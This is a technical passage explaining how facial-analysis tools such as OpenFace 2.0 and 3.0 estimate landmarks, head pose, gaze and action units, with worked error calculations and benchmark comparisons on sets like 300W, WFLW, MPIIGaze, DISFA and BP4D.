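Researchers usually score landmarks by their normalised mean error (NME). They average the distance in pixels between each estimated landmark and the point an annotator marked, then divide by the distance between the outer corners of the eyes so that errors on large and small faces are comparable.

Suppose the outer corners of the woman's eyes are 90 pixels apart. The program places one landmark 3 pixels too far right and 4 too low, an error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Two others are off by 1 and 3 pixels. The mean error of the three landmarks is 3 pixels, and the NME is 3 ÷ 90, or 3.3%.

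Hu and colleagues compared the two versions of OpenFace on two standard benchmarks, 300W (689 test images with 68 landmarks each) and WFLW (2,500 test images with 98 each). On 300W, the NME was 5.20% for version 2.0 and 2.87% for version 3.0. On WFLW, it was 7.11% for version 2.0 and 4.02% for version 3.0. An adult's outer eye corners are roughly 9 centimetres apart, so a pixel on the woman's face is about a millimetre. At the 300W error rates, the average landmark would be off by 4.7 millimetres with version 2.0 and 2.6 millimetres with version 3.0. Slightly lowering the brows may move them no further than these errors.

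The comparison somewhat favours version 3.0, because its training data included images from both benchmarks, while version 2.0's did not include WFLW. Version 2.0 also outputs only 68 points, so its WFLW score must come from a subset of the points or a conversion. Version 3.0's two scores are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published two years earlier, which suggests that the improvement comes from adopting their method.

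An average over all landmarks also hides large differences between parts of the face. On WFLW, Zhou and colleagues found an error of 5.84% for the outline of the face and 3.27% for points on features such as the eyes and mouth, which matter more for most action units. Zero error is not a realistic target. On COFW, a benchmark of partly hidden faces, they list an error of 5.60% for human annotators and 4.62% for their own network (both relative to the distance between the pupils).

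Newer methods have not changed these scores much. Yang and Yeh trained a network without soft-argmax and reached 3.99% on WFLW, so two-peaked heatmaps seem to do little harm on average.

### Other sets of landmarks

The number of landmarks varies between tools. LibreFace, another free toolkit, uses five to align the face. Google's MediaPipe, common in phone and web applications, fits a mesh of 478 landmarks, including ten on the irises. So a researcher who switches tools cannot assume that a numbered point refers to the same place on the face, or that a lower NME means a better tool.

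*FreqFLD* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2026) merged the landmark sets of four benchmarks, which have 19, 29, 68 and 98 points, into a single set of 124 so that one network could train on all four. On the difficult part of 300W, adding the other three benchmarks to the training data reduced the error from 4.97% to 4.52%. The network's overall errors, 3.08% on 300W and 4.50% on WFLW, were slightly higher than those of OpenFace 3.0, which suggests that more varied training faces help but do not make up for differences in method.

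### What causes failure

Wan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAHCD-Net*, distinguish three sources of difficulty. Turning the head or making a strong expression changes the arrangement of the landmarks, a hand or an extreme angle hides some of them, and blur or bad light adds noise. The results of Zhou and colleagues on WFLW show how much each matters for the method in OpenFace 3.0:

| Test images | Mean error (NME) | Images with an error above 10% |
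|---|---|---|
| All | 4.02% | 2.32% |
| Large head turn or tilt | 6.76% | 11.69% |
| Partly hidden face | 4.80% | 4.76% |
| Blur | 4.58% | 3.24% |
| Strong expression | 4.27% | 2.24% |
| Difficult lighting | 3.97% | 1.58% |

Head pose is by far the largest problem, with a failure rate five times the overall rate. Lighting alone did no harm on average in these photographs, but a dark room can make a webcam picture blurred and grainy. When Zhou and colleagues trained their network on 300W and tested it on separate videos, the error was 3.97% in good light but 8.42% in the hardest videos, which combined blur with heavy obstruction.

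Version 2.0 is also less accurate on turned heads. On Menpo, its landmark method had a median error of 2.23% of face size for frontal faces and 5.39% for profiles. Some other methods did far worse, with errors above 35% on the inner landmarks of profile faces. Zadeh and colleagues reported medians because a few complete failures can dominate a mean.

Small faces give the program too little detail. Baltrušaitis and colleagues got the best results when a face measured at least 100 pixels from ear to ear, and a face in one tile of a large group call may be smaller than that.

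Programs can also fail on faces that differ in ethnicity or age from those in their training data. *NeoLoc-68* (2026) tested landmark software on images of newborns in hospital. Dlib failed to detect the face in 87% of the images, and FAN, a neural network for landmarks, failed in 25%.

### How failure shows and spreads

Misplaced landmarks are harder to notice than an undetected face, which leaves a gap in the data. Both versions of OpenFace output a full set of points even if a hand covers the mouth. In version 2.0, the shape model fills in the hidden points, and in version 3.0, the soft-argmax returns a position even when the heatmap has no clear peak. RetinaFace's confidence score doesn't reveal these errors because it measures only whether a face is present.

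OpenFace 2.0 also records a confidence value and a success flag for every frame, and researchers often discard frames where tracking failed. This can bias a study, because tracking fails most when people turn away or cover their faces. A study of embarrassment, for instance, could lose many of the moments when people lower their heads and turn aside. Plotting the landmarks over the video can reveal errors that the flag misses, such as slow drift or a sudden jump when the detector restarts.

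Landmark errors affect most of what the program does next. Version 2.0 calculates head pose from the landmarks and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard image of 112 × 112 pixels, from which it estimates action units. If all the landmarks sit too low on the woman's face, her brows will be too high in the standard image and may look raised. The program also uses the strengths of the shape modes to estimate action units, so a brow point that slips onto her glasses can affect the score for AU4 in two ways. Version 3.0 estimates action units, gaze and emotion from the landmarks combined with general features of the face image. A misplaced landmark can affect all three estimates, although the general features may partly compensate.

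A constant tracking error does less damage than a brief one, because Version 2.0 subtracts each person's median feature values over the recording, which largely cancels an error that is present throughout. A slip that lasts half a second remains, and can look like a short, strong movement. It would hardly change the woman's average AU4 over an hour, but a researcher looking for her strongest frown might pick the frame where the tracking failed.

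## Estimating head pose and gaze direction

Landmarks are points in a flat picture, so a program has to recover the third dimension to estimate which way the woman on the video call is facing and where her eyes point. It usually starts with head pose, because the geometric method for gaze depends on where the eyeballs are and how the head is turned.

### Matching a 3D face to the picture

Six numbers describe a head pose. Three give the head's position relative to the camera: how far to the side, how far up or down, and how far away. The other three give its rotation: yaw about a vertical axis, pitch about an axis through the ears, and roll about an axis from the back of the head to the nose.

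OpenFace 2.0 finds these numbers with the same 3D face model that helps it place the landmarks. It searches for the pose in which a camera would picture the model's points where the landmarks actually are. Computer scientists call this the perspective-n-point problem (PnP), where n is the number of points. A model point m, once rotated and moved into place, sits at

(X, Y, Z) = R · m + t

and appears in the picture at the pixel

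u = f · X ÷ Z + cₓ
v = f · Y ÷ Z + cᵧ

where

- R is the head's rotation and t its position
- f is the camera's focal length, in pixels
- (cₓ, cᵧ) is the centre of the picture

Dividing by the distance Z makes a face look smaller when it is further away. The program chooses the R and t that minimise the squared distances between the predicted pixels and the landmarks. Each landmark gives two equations, so three landmarks give enough equations for the six unknowns, but up to four different poses can fit them. With 68 landmarks, there is normally one best pose, and small errors partly cancel out.

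A few badly misplaced landmarks can still distort the result. *ReVA-HPE* (Vasileiou, Filntisis et al., 2026) guards against this by running 300 rounds in which it solves for head pose from random subsets of landmarks. It looks for the pose that puts the most landmarks within 5 pixels of their predicted positions.

Most of the evidence for yaw comes from how parts of the face at different depths move relative to each other. Suppose the woman is 60 cm from the camera, each pixel covers about a millimetre of her face, and the tip of her nose is 50 mm in front of her eye corners. When she turns her head by 10 degrees, her nose moves about 9 pixels sideways relative to her eyes, while the distance between her outer eye corners shrinks only from 90 pixels to 89. If her nose stuck out 60 mm and the program assumed 50, it would estimate the same turn as 12 degrees from the nose alone. OpenFace reduces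 such errors by adapting the shape of its model to each face.

Tools also describe rotation in different ways. According to *API calls*, a page of OpenFace's documentation, the program gives its angles in radians (0.17 radians is about 10 degrees) and combines them in the order R = Rx · Ry · Rz. Applying the same three angles in a different order gives a different pose, so a researcher cannot simply copy them into another program.

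The angles are also relative to the camera, not to the room. If the woman tips the lid of her laptop back by 10 degrees, her measured pitch changes by 10 degrees even though her head has not moved. A head tilt of that size made a face look dominant to most of the Mayangna participants.

### What a guessed focal length changes

The projection equation includes the focal length f, which OpenFace's users often don't know. For webcams with a 640 × 480 picture, the documentation suggests 500 pixels. Suppose the true value for the woman's webcam is 600 pixels. Her outer eye corners are 90 mm apart in reality and 90 pixels apart in the picture, so her true distance is 600 × 90 ÷ 90 = 600 mm. The guessed focal length gives 500 × 90 ÷ 90 = 500 mm, which is 10 cm too close.

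An error in the guessed focal length affects the estimated rotation less. It hardly matters when her face is in the middle of the picture. If her face is 150 pixels off to one side, the program also has to work out the direction from the camera to her head. The true angle is 14.0 degrees, but a focal length of 500 pixels gives 16.7, so her estimated yaw will be off by roughly 2.7 degrees.

OpenFace scales its assumed focal length for other picture sizes. A log of an OpenFace run on an upright video, posted by Drexel University, shows a focal length of 1,421.88 pixels and a picture centre that implies a frame of 1080 × 1920. This focal length is the average of 500 scaled up by the width (843.75) and 500 scaled up by the height (2,000). By the same rule, a video from the same camera held sideways would get a focal length of 1,312.5, and OpenFace would place the same face 8% closer.

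Someone who controls the camera can measure its focal length instead of guessing it. Driver-monitoring researchers can do this because the camera stays fixed in the car. *intrApose Monocular Driver 6 DOF Head Pose Estimation Leveraging Camera Intrinsics* (2023) uses the measured camera values as input along with the picture.

### How accurate head pose is

The table gives mean errors in degrees, averaged over yaw, pitch and roll, on three collections of videos with known head poses.

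| Method | Biwi | BU | ICT-3DHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace (2016) | 6.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| OpenFace 2.0 (2018) | not tested | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| ReVA-HPE (2026) | 2.5 | not tested | not tested |

The first OpenFace was usually more accurate on Biwi than its mean error of 6.0 degrees suggests. Baltrušaitis and colleagues also reported a median error of 2.6 degrees, so a minority of large errors must have raised the mean. Newer methods may be better largely because they make such errors less often.

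ReVA-HPE starts from a single photograph of the person. Software builds a 3D avatar from it and renders the avatar from 20 known angles. A neural network compares each rendering with the video frame and estimates how far the head has turned between the two. Each comparison gives a candidate pose, and the program averages the largest group of candidates that agree to within 10 degrees. This takes almost ten seconds per frame. A faster variant takes about a tenth of a second and has an error of 2.85 degrees.

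PnP still supplies the head's position in the first photograph. On Biwi, these estimates were off by 8 mm sideways, 11 mm vertically and 32 mm in depth. Depth is the hardest to estimate because a face looks only slightly larger when it moves a few centimetres towards the camera.

Vasileiou and colleagues also tried taking the rotation in that first photograph from PnP. This raised the error on Biwi only to 3.3 degrees. For the FaMoS collection, they used a camera placed below the face, at an angle similar to that of a phone lying on a desk. There the pitch error reached 35 degrees, compared with 6.7 for the full method.

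Published errors can also depend on which frames the researchers counted. *VGGT-HPE* (Vasileiou, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) re-ran several methods on Biwi with the same face detector. TRG's published error was 2.75 degrees, but its error in the new test was 5.15 degrees. The published figure covered only the frames in which TRG's own software had found a face.

The error grows as the head turns, which none of these averages show. 6DRepNet, a widely used network for estimating head rotation, was off by 2.8 degrees on nearly frontal faces but by 13.3 degrees when the head had turned by about 70 degrees. Head pose estimates are therefore least reliable when someone turns right away from the screen, although they usually still show that the person has turned.

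OpenFace 3.0 appears to have dropped head-pose estimation. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares facial analysis tools and describes a head-pose component for version 2.0 but none for 3.0. This may be one reason some researchers still use the older software. For example, *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) used OpenFace 2.2.0 to extract head pose, gaze and action units from recordings of 251 people. Researchers can also estimate head pose by passing version 3.0's landmarks to a separate perspective-n-point (PnP) program.

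### Gaze from the geometry of the eye

OpenFace 2.0 estimates gaze by treating the eyeball as a sphere. It first finds landmarks on the eyelids, the iris and the pupil, using the same kind of model that the original OpenFace used for the whole face. Baltrušaitis and colleagues trained this eye model on SynthesEyes, a collection of computer-generated eye images.

The program then draws a line from the camera through the pupil's position in the picture and calculates where it meets the front of the eyeball, which gives the pupil's position in three dimensions. The gaze direction is the line from the centre of the eyeball through the pupil.

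In symbols, let e be the centre of the eyeball, r its radius and d the direction of the line from the camera, with length 1. The pupil p and the gaze direction g are

p = d · (d·e − √((d·e)² − |e|² + r²))
g = (p − e) ÷ r

The line enters the eyeball at the front and leaves at the back. The minus sign before the root selects the front.

For the woman on the call, we can assume that the centre of one eye is 600 mm straight in front of the camera and that the eyeball has a radius of 12 mm. The camera's true focal length is 600 pixels. If she looks into the lens, her pupil appears at the centre of the eye. If it appears 2 pixels to the side, the line from the camera through the pupil meets the eyeball about 2 mm off centre, so her eye has turned by 9.4 degrees.

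An error of one pixel in locating the pupil shifts the estimated gaze direction by 4.7 degrees, so the program has to locate the pupil to a fraction of a pixel to be accurate to a degree or two. Doubling the number of pixels across the face would halve the effect of a one-pixel error.

The centre of the eyeball matters just as much, but the camera cannot record it, so the program has to infer it from the head's position and rotation. An error of 3 degrees in head pose can therefore shift the estimated gaze direction by about 3 degrees.

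OpenFace calculates a separate gaze direction for each eye. The two directions should differ slightly because the eyes turn inwards to look at something nearby. The woman's eyes are about 6 cm apart, so their directions differ by nearly 6 degrees when she looks at something 60 cm away. A much larger difference suggests that the program has misplaced one of the pupils.

### Gaze from a trained network

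OpenFace 3.0 estimates gaze directly from the landmarks and image features, without a geometric calculation. Four separate layers of its network estimate the yaw and pitch of each eye. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimated angles and the true ones.

Yaw ψ and pitch θ can be converted into a direction (up to the choice of axes) with

g = (cos θ sin ψ, sin θ, cos θ cos ψ)

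Researchers usually report gaze error as the angle between the estimated and true directions. If yaw is off by 3 degrees and pitch by 4, this angle is about 5 degrees. Head-pose errors are averages over separate angles, so they are not directly comparable with gaze errors.

A network can learn from cues that the geometric method does not use, such as the shape of the eyelids or the shadow beside the nose. It can also learn patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. According to *EyeTheia* (2026), gaze estimates depend strongly on whether the training data match the intended use in camera placement, viewing distance and screen geometry. A network trained on people holding phones may therefore do poorly on people sitting at laptops.

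### Comparing the errors

Hu and colleagues compared the two versions of OpenFace on MPIIGaze, which contains images of people using laptops in everyday surroundings, and Gaze360, which covers gaze in all directions and a wide range of head poses.

| Method | MPIIGaze | Gaze360 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 9.10° | 26.7° |
| OpenFace 3.0, gaze only | 4.62° | 13.7° |
| OpenFace 3.0, several tasks together | 4.25° | 10.7° |
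| OpenFace 3.0, several tasks with learned weights | 2.56° | 10.6° |
| Best specialised network they listed | 3.14° | 10.0° |

Training the network on action units and emotions as well as gaze improved its gaze estimates. Letting it learn how much weight to give each task reduced the error on MPIIGaze much further but made almost no difference on Gaze360. It is unclear why the gains differed so much, and the error on other recordings may be higher than the 2.56 degrees measured on MPIIGaze.

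The comparison with version 2.0 is unequal. Hu and colleagues used training data from both MPIIGaze and Gaze360 for version 3.0, so it was trained on cameras, rooms and postures similar to those in the test images. Version 2.0 was trained on neither collection and learned its eye landmarks from synthetic eyes. Its score of 9.10 also matches the one Baltrušaitis and colleagues published in 2018 for a subset of 750 images, so the two versions may not have been tested on the same images.

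Learned methods are not always more accurate on unfamiliar data. In the 2018 comparison, where no method had trained on MPIIGaze, a neural network trained on synthetic and real eyes was off by 11.12 degrees, two degrees more than OpenFace 2.0.

Networks have improved since then, but they are still less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) reports an error of 4.23 degrees on ETH-XGaze, a large collection of gaze images, and 6.93 degrees in a cross-domain test on MPIIFaceGaze, which extends MPIIGaze with full-face images. Harder images may explain part of the difference. Even so, an error of 7 degrees seems more realistic than 2.56 degrees for a new group of laptop users.

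### From degrees to centimetres

What these errors mean in practice depends on how far the person is from the thing they are looking at. For someone looking straight at a screen,

error on the screen = viewing distance × tan(angular error)

| Mean error | Where it comes from | At 60 cm | At 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56° | Best OpenFace 3.0 variant, MPIIGaze | 2.7 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 6.93° | Recent network, cross-domain test | 7.3 cm | 24 cm |
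| 9.10° | OpenFace 2.0, MPIIGaze | 9.6 cm | 32 cm |
| 10.6° | Best OpenFace 3.0 variant, Gaze360 | 11 cm | 37 cm |
| 26.7° | OpenFace 2.0, Gaze360 | 30 cm | 101 cm |

If the woman's laptop shows nine colleagues in a grid, each tile is about 10 cm wide and 6 cm high. With an error of 9.6 cm, the program could easily assign her gaze to the wrong colleague, though it would more often pick the right one if the error were 2.7 cm. Both errors are too large for the program to tell which line of a document she is reading.

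Eye contact is a similar problem. If a colleague's face appears 8 cm below the webcam, looking at the face and looking into the lens differ by only 7.6 degrees, which is less than OpenFace 2.0's average error.

Averaging over many frames reduces random errors, such as jitter in the estimated pupil position, but not errors that are always in the same direction.

To find the point on the screen where the woman is looking, the program also needs the positions of her eyes and the screen. Suppose it correctly estimates that she is looking 20 degrees below the lens. At her true distance of 60 cm, her gaze meets the screen 21.8 cm below the camera. If a guessed focal length puts her at 50 cm, the program will calculate 18.2 cm, an error of 3.6 cm even though the gaze angle is correct.

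### Glasses, eyelids, head turns and distance

Glasses make gaze direction harder to estimate. The bright reflection of a screen can cover the pupil, and a thick frame can resemble the edge of an eyelid. Strong lenses also bend the light, so the pupil appears slightly away from its true position.

Eyelids often cover part of the iris and sometimes part of the pupil, especially when a person has narrow or drooping lids, smiles broadly or looks down. Suppose the woman's pupil is 4 mm across and her upper lid hides the top millimetre. The middle of the visible part is then half a millimetre below the pupil's centre, and a program that confused the two would estimate her gaze 2.4 degrees too low. A good eye model can infer some of the hidden part from the rest of the iris, but little of the iris may be visible when she looks down at her keyboard.

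When the head turns, the nose can hide the far eye, and the visible part of the near eye becomes narrower. The program also has to separate eye movement from head movement. If a woman turns her head 30 degrees to the left and keeps looking at the camera, her eyes must turn about 30 degrees to the right. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* tested two ways of giving a network information about head pose. Using it to adjust how the network processed the image worked better than adding it to the other features, by only 0.08 degrees on familiar data but by 0.38 degrees on unfamiliar data.

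The eye covers fewer pixels in the image when the face is farther from the camera. If the woman moves back from 60 cm to 120 cm, a one-pixel error in the position of her pupil changes her estimated gaze by 9.5 degrees instead of 4.7. The screen is also twice as far away, so the same pixel error misplaces her gaze on it by about 20 cm instead of 5 cm.

### Infrared trackers and calibration

Laboratories that need to know which word someone is reading normally use an infrared eye tracker. It shines invisible light at the eyes, which makes the pupil stand out even if the iris is dark and creates a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The pupil moves relative to this reflection when the eye turns, but the two move almost together when the head shifts a little, so the tracker can distinguish eye movements from head movements better than a webcam can. Manufacturers typically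 quote errors of about half a degree in good conditions, or half a centimetre at 60 cm.

Such accuracy depends on calibration, in which the person looks at a series of dots in known positions and the software learns to correct its estimates. Calibration is needed partly because the spot on the retina with the sharpest vision lies slightly to one side of the eyeball's axis, so a person's line of sight differs from that axis by several degrees. This angle varies between people, and a camera cannot measure it from the outside.

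In a simple case, the woman looks in turn at three dots on a horizontal line, which are 15 cm left of the centre of the screen, at the centre and 15 cm right of it. The software places her gaze 9 cm to the left, 5 cm to the right and 19 cm to the right. With positions to the left counted as negative, subtracting 5 cm and then multiplying by 15 ÷ 14 corrects all three. If the software later places her gaze 12 cm to the right, the corrected position is 7.5 cm to the right. Real systems use more dots and correct vertical errors as well.

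Calibration works on a webcam too. It removes constant errors from the eyelids, glasses or focal length as long as conditions stay the same, but it cannot sharpen a blurred image of the pupil. The user may have to repeat it after moving the chair, putting on glasses or tilting the screen.

OpenFace can estimate gaze from recordings of people who never did a calibration task, but its estimates then contain a constant error for each person. Researchers can often avoid relying on the exact direction by comparing the same person's gaze at different times, for example by testing whether it moves further from the screen late in a video call than at the start. This works only if the person's camera, screen and seat stay in place, and a change in gaze direction doesn't show that the person has stopped listening.

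## How software detects action units

A certified coder looks for changes from the face at rest, such as new creases between the brows. OpenFace 2.0 approximates this procedure with fairly simple statistics. OpenFace 3.0 uses a neural network that also estimates gaze and emotion. Both were trained on video that people had scored by hand, and the main collections of such video show only a few dozen people each.

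### OpenFace 2.0: creases, shape and a weighted sum

The program describes the aligned picture, which is 112 pixels square, with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). These record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within squares of 8 × 8 pixels. When the woman on the video call lowers her brows, vertical creases can form between them. The brightness in those squares then changes sharply from left to right, and the corresponding numbers go up. In the 2016 version, Baltrušaitis and colleagues used 12 × 12 histograms of 31 numbers each, or 4,464 numbers per face.

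Many of these numbers rise and fall together, so the program uses principal component analysis (PCA) to replace them with a smaller set of 1,391 patterns that keeps 95% of the variation. It then adds the face-shape values from its landmark model, which can capture movements that leave no crease. Finally, it subtracts the person's median from each value.

For each action unit, a linear support vector machine (SVM) decides whether the unit is present. It calculates

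score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x values describe the face, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means that the unit is present. Training looks for the weights that separate faces with the unit from faces without it by the widest margin.

Suppose the AU4 detector used only two values, one for creases (weight 0.8) and one for lowered brows (weight 0.5), with b = −1.5. A crease value of 2 and a brow value of 1 would give 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.6, so the program would report AU4. If the brows came down just as far without a crease, the score would be −1.0 and the program would miss the movement.

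The program estimates intensity with support vector regression (SVR), which is also a weighted sum but is trained to fit the coders' grades from 0 to 5. Version 2.0 estimates the presence of 18 units and the intensity of all of them except AU28, sucking in the lips. Separate models estimate presence and intensity, so their results can conflict. For example, the program may give AU4 an intensity of 1 in a frame where it marks the unit as absent.

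This method was already old-fashioned in 2018, but it did well. Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared version 2.0's intensity scores with human grades on DISFA, the collection of videos of people watching film clips, and found an average correlation of 0.59. Two deep neural networks they rebuilt for comparison reached 0.53 and 0.51. Version 2.0's correlations for individual action units ranged from 0.85 for AU12 (lip corners up) and AU25 (lips apart) to 0.22 for AU20 (lips stretched sideways), with AU4 at 0.70.

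### Person normalisation

Subtracting the median is the first of two corrections for how a particular face looks at rest. Suppose the distance between brow and eye in the aligned picture is 20 pixels for most people at rest. For the woman, whose brows sit low, it is 17 at rest and 14 when she frowns. Without a correction, her resting face would look like a frown. The table shows what the correction does in three clips.

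| Share of clip spent frowning | Median distance | Frowning frames after subtraction | Resting frames after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | −3 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 0 | +3 |
| 100% | 14 | 0 | none |

The correction works as intended in the first clip, but in the third it makes the frown disappear. The second clip is worse in a way, because the frown disappears and her relaxed brows now look raised, so the program may report AU1 or AU2 whenever she stops frowning. The median fails this way once she frowns for more than half the clip.

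The second correction, which applies only to intensity, subtracts a low percentile of a person's scores over the recording from all of that person's scores. Suppose a man's lip corners turn up naturally, and after the first correction the program still gives him 0.8 for AU12 at rest and 2.8 when he smiles. If the low percentile is 0.8, his scores become 0 and 2.0. Baltrušaitis and colleagues chose the percentile using validation data. This step needs only a small share of resting frames, but it cannot restore a frown that the median removed in the first step, and it would also subtract any part of a constant frown that remained.

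The corrections are still worth using for most recordings. In a test mainly on five people from DISFA, Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared models that used both corrections with models that used only a single image of each person. The average correlation with human grades was 0.56 with the corrections and 0.43 without. For AU2, it was 0.46 with them and 0.02 without. But for AU14, the dimpler, the correlation was higher without the corrections (0.38) than with them (0.28).

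A researcher who expects long frowns, as in recordings of people in pain, can add footage of the same person at rest to the file. This footage would have to make up more than half of the total to correct the median. In live use, the program can only take the median of the frames so far, so the woman's baseline may shift during the call.

### OpenFace 3.0: one vector per action unit

Version 3.0 passes the aligned face through EfficientNet, an image network first trained to recognise people. That task mostly requires ignoring expression, so the network needs further training to become sensitive to facial movement. The program joins the network's output to the landmark coordinates and uses the same combined list of numbers to predict action units, gaze and emotion.

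A separate layer for each action unit turns the shared list into a vector, a short list of numbers about that unit. The program then measures how similar each pair of vectors is:

similarity = a·b ÷ (|a| |b|)

These similarities form a graph whose points are the units, with stronger links between units whose vectors are more similar. Another layer, a graph convolution, updates each vector using the vectors linked to it. Suppose the vector for AU6 is (3, 4), for AU12 (4, 3) and for AU4 (−4, 3). The similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 between AU6 and AU12, and 0 between AU6 and AU4. The update therefore mixes information between AU6 and AU12 but excludes AU4. The program builds a new graph for every face.

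Raised cheeks (AU6) and raised lip corners (AU12) often occur together, and a network that has learned this pattern can use one unit to help detect the other when it is hard to see. But a strong AU12 can raise the cheeks by itself, and the network may then wrongly report both units.

The software estimates the probability that each unit is present. In their comparison of toolkits, Wu and colleagues list no intensity estimates for version 3.0. Hu and colleagues asked students trying out the toolkit to measure the "intensity" of AU26, but they trained the network only to judge whether units are present. A score of 0.95 for AU26 means that the network gives a high probability that the jaw has dropped, though the drop may be slight.

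Hu and colleagues also don't describe any person normalisation. Without it, version 3.0 shouldn't erase a constant frown, but it can't directly adjust for a person whose brows naturally sit low.

### Rare units and competing tasks

To stop the network from simply never reporting rare units, Hu and colleagues use a weighted loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of action units, yᵢ is 1 if the coder scored unit i and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the network's probability that the unit is present. The weight wᵢ is inversely proportional to how often the unit occurs, so a unit in 2% of frames counts ten times as much as one in 20%.

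The extra pᵢ in the second half reduces the loss from easy absences, so that thousands of frames in which nothing happens don't outweigh the few mistakes that matter. If the unit is absent and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the extra factor cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.011. If the network wrongly gives 0.8, the loss falls only from 1.61 to 1.29.

The network also has to divide its capacity between action units, gaze and emotion. Their losses are in different units, and simply adding them could let one task dominate. Hu and colleagues let the network learn the balance:

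total = L_AU ÷ 2σ²_AU + L_gaze ÷ 2σ²_gaze + L_emotion ÷ 2σ²_emotion + log σ²_AU + log σ²_gaze + log σ²_emotion

Each σ² represents the network's uncertainty on that task. A larger σ² lowers that task's weight, and the logarithms stop the network from raising every σ² without limit. For a fixed loss L, the total is smallest when σ² = L ÷ 2, which gives the task a weight of 1 ÷ L. If the AU loss is 0.5 and the gaze loss is 20, their weights become 2 and 0.05, and each contributes 1 to the total. Reducing either loss by 10% then lowers the total by about the same amount, whatever the units.

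Sharing one network also saves time. On the same computer, without its graphics card, version 3.0 took 38 milliseconds per frame and version 2.0 took 75. LibreFace, which does fewer tasks, took 33. At these speeds, an hour of video at 30 frames per second would take version 3.0 about 68 minutes and version 2.0 about 135 minutes. A human coder working at Rosenberg's average rate would need 100 hours.

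### The people in the training data

Two collections, DISFA and BP4D, dominate research on AU detection. Hu and colleagues describe both in *UAU-Net* (2026). DISFA has 130,815 frames of 27 people, 12 women and 15 men, watching online videos. Coders graded 12 action units in each frame from 0 to 5. Hu and colleagues list DISFA as 27 hours of video, but at 30 frames per second it would last about 73 minutes. BP4D has about 140,000 labelled frames of 41 people, 23 women and 18 men. Each person took part in eight laboratory sessions meant to provoke spontaneous expressions, including one in which they held a hand in ice water.

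These frame counts make the collections look larger than they are. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a two-second frown provides about 60 examples of AU4 that are little more useful for training than one. Researchers usually split the people into three groups, train on two and test on the third. For DISFA, that means training on 18 people and testing on nine.

Rare units are affected most. If only three of the 18 people pull down their lip corners (AU15) for more than a moment, a network could do well in training by learning what those three people look like, and would then fail on the other nine. Giving AU15 a larger weight makes the same three faces count more in training, but doesn't add examples from anyone else.

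Training on more collections helps, though each has gaps. Version 2.0 was also trained on recordings of people with shoulder pain, conversations with emotional characters and actors' portrayals, as well as 3D face scans. The collections label different sets of units. The standard DISFA test covers eight units and the BP4D test twelve, but only AUs 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 are in both. The lack of labelled examples is one reason why, as *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025) notes, most detectors cover only some of the 44 units.

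Larger networks do not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues trained detectors of different sizes on six collections combined. The best had 86 million parameters and an average F1 of 63.4 (researchers in this field usually multiply F1 by 100). A detector with 309 million parameters reached 62.2, and one with 23 million reached 60.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks overfit to common units and do worse on rare ones as a result.

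### Scores on DISFA and BP4D

The table gives average F1 scores. All rows but the last come from Hu and colleagues. The last comes from *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the highest averages among the methods it compares.

| Method | DISFA | BP4D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 50 | 53 |
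| Py-Feat, another free toolkit | 54 | 55 |
| LibreFace | 61 | 62 |
| OpenFace 3.0, action units only | 56 | 57 |
| OpenFace 3.0, several tasks together | 60 | 62 |
| OpenFace 3.0, several tasks with learned weights | 59 | 59 |
| Best specialised models that Hu and colleagues compared | 66 | 66 |
| Li and colleagues | 71.9 | 68.5 |

If AU4 appears in 100 frames of a clip, a detector with an F1 of 60 might find 60 of them and wrongly report AU4 in 40 others.

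Training on gaze and emotion as well improved action unit detection by 4 or 5 points. Adding learned task weights reduced that gain but gave version 3.0 its best gaze result, the error of 2.56 degrees on MPIIGaze. Hu and colleagues report 60 and 62 for action units alongside 2.56 degrees for gaze, but no single variant achieved all three.

Averages also hide large differences between units. On BP4D, Li and colleagues' network scored 88.7 for AU12 but 56.0 for AU4 and 48.4 for AU2, partly because F1 tends to be lower for rarer movements. In a 2015 competition, the organisers tested an early version of OpenFace on unreleased BP4D recordings, and it scored 82 for AU12 but only 25 for AU4, the unit behind the "angry" label on the video call.

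The released software may not reproduce the published scores. When Wu and colleagues ran the released toolkits on one set of test people, version 2.0 scored 48.0 on DISFA and 69.5 on BP4D, while version 3.0 scored 73.1 and 27.8. The two high scores may mean that some of the test people were in the toolkits' training data. The 27.8 would make sense if the released version 3.0 detects only the eight DISFA units. It would then score zero on seven of the twelve BP4D units, and an average of 67 on the other five would give 27.9 overall. Wu and colleagues do not give this explanation. Anyone planning to use the toolkit should check which units it reports.

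### Everyday video

Aff-Wild2 is a collection of 558 videos filmed outside the laboratory, with varied lighting, head positions and backgrounds. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) describes an entry to a recurring contest that uses these videos. The team took an image network trained to recognise emotions and added a small network to detect 12 action units. The combined system had an F1 of 54.7 on the validation videos, compared with 39.0 for the organisers' baseline and 58.0 for the best method listed in the paper.

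Averaging the scores over neighbouring frames added about one point. This removes flicker, but it can also flatten a movement that lasts only a few frames. Choosing the best threshold for each unit added a tenth or two of a point. These thresholds were chosen on the same videos used to test the method, which slightly favours it.

A network that received only the sound still reached an F1 of 31.3. Speech sounds indicate when the lips part, and a program can often guess common action units correctly. An F1 of 39 on this collection is therefore less impressive than it may seem.

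### Transformers and language models

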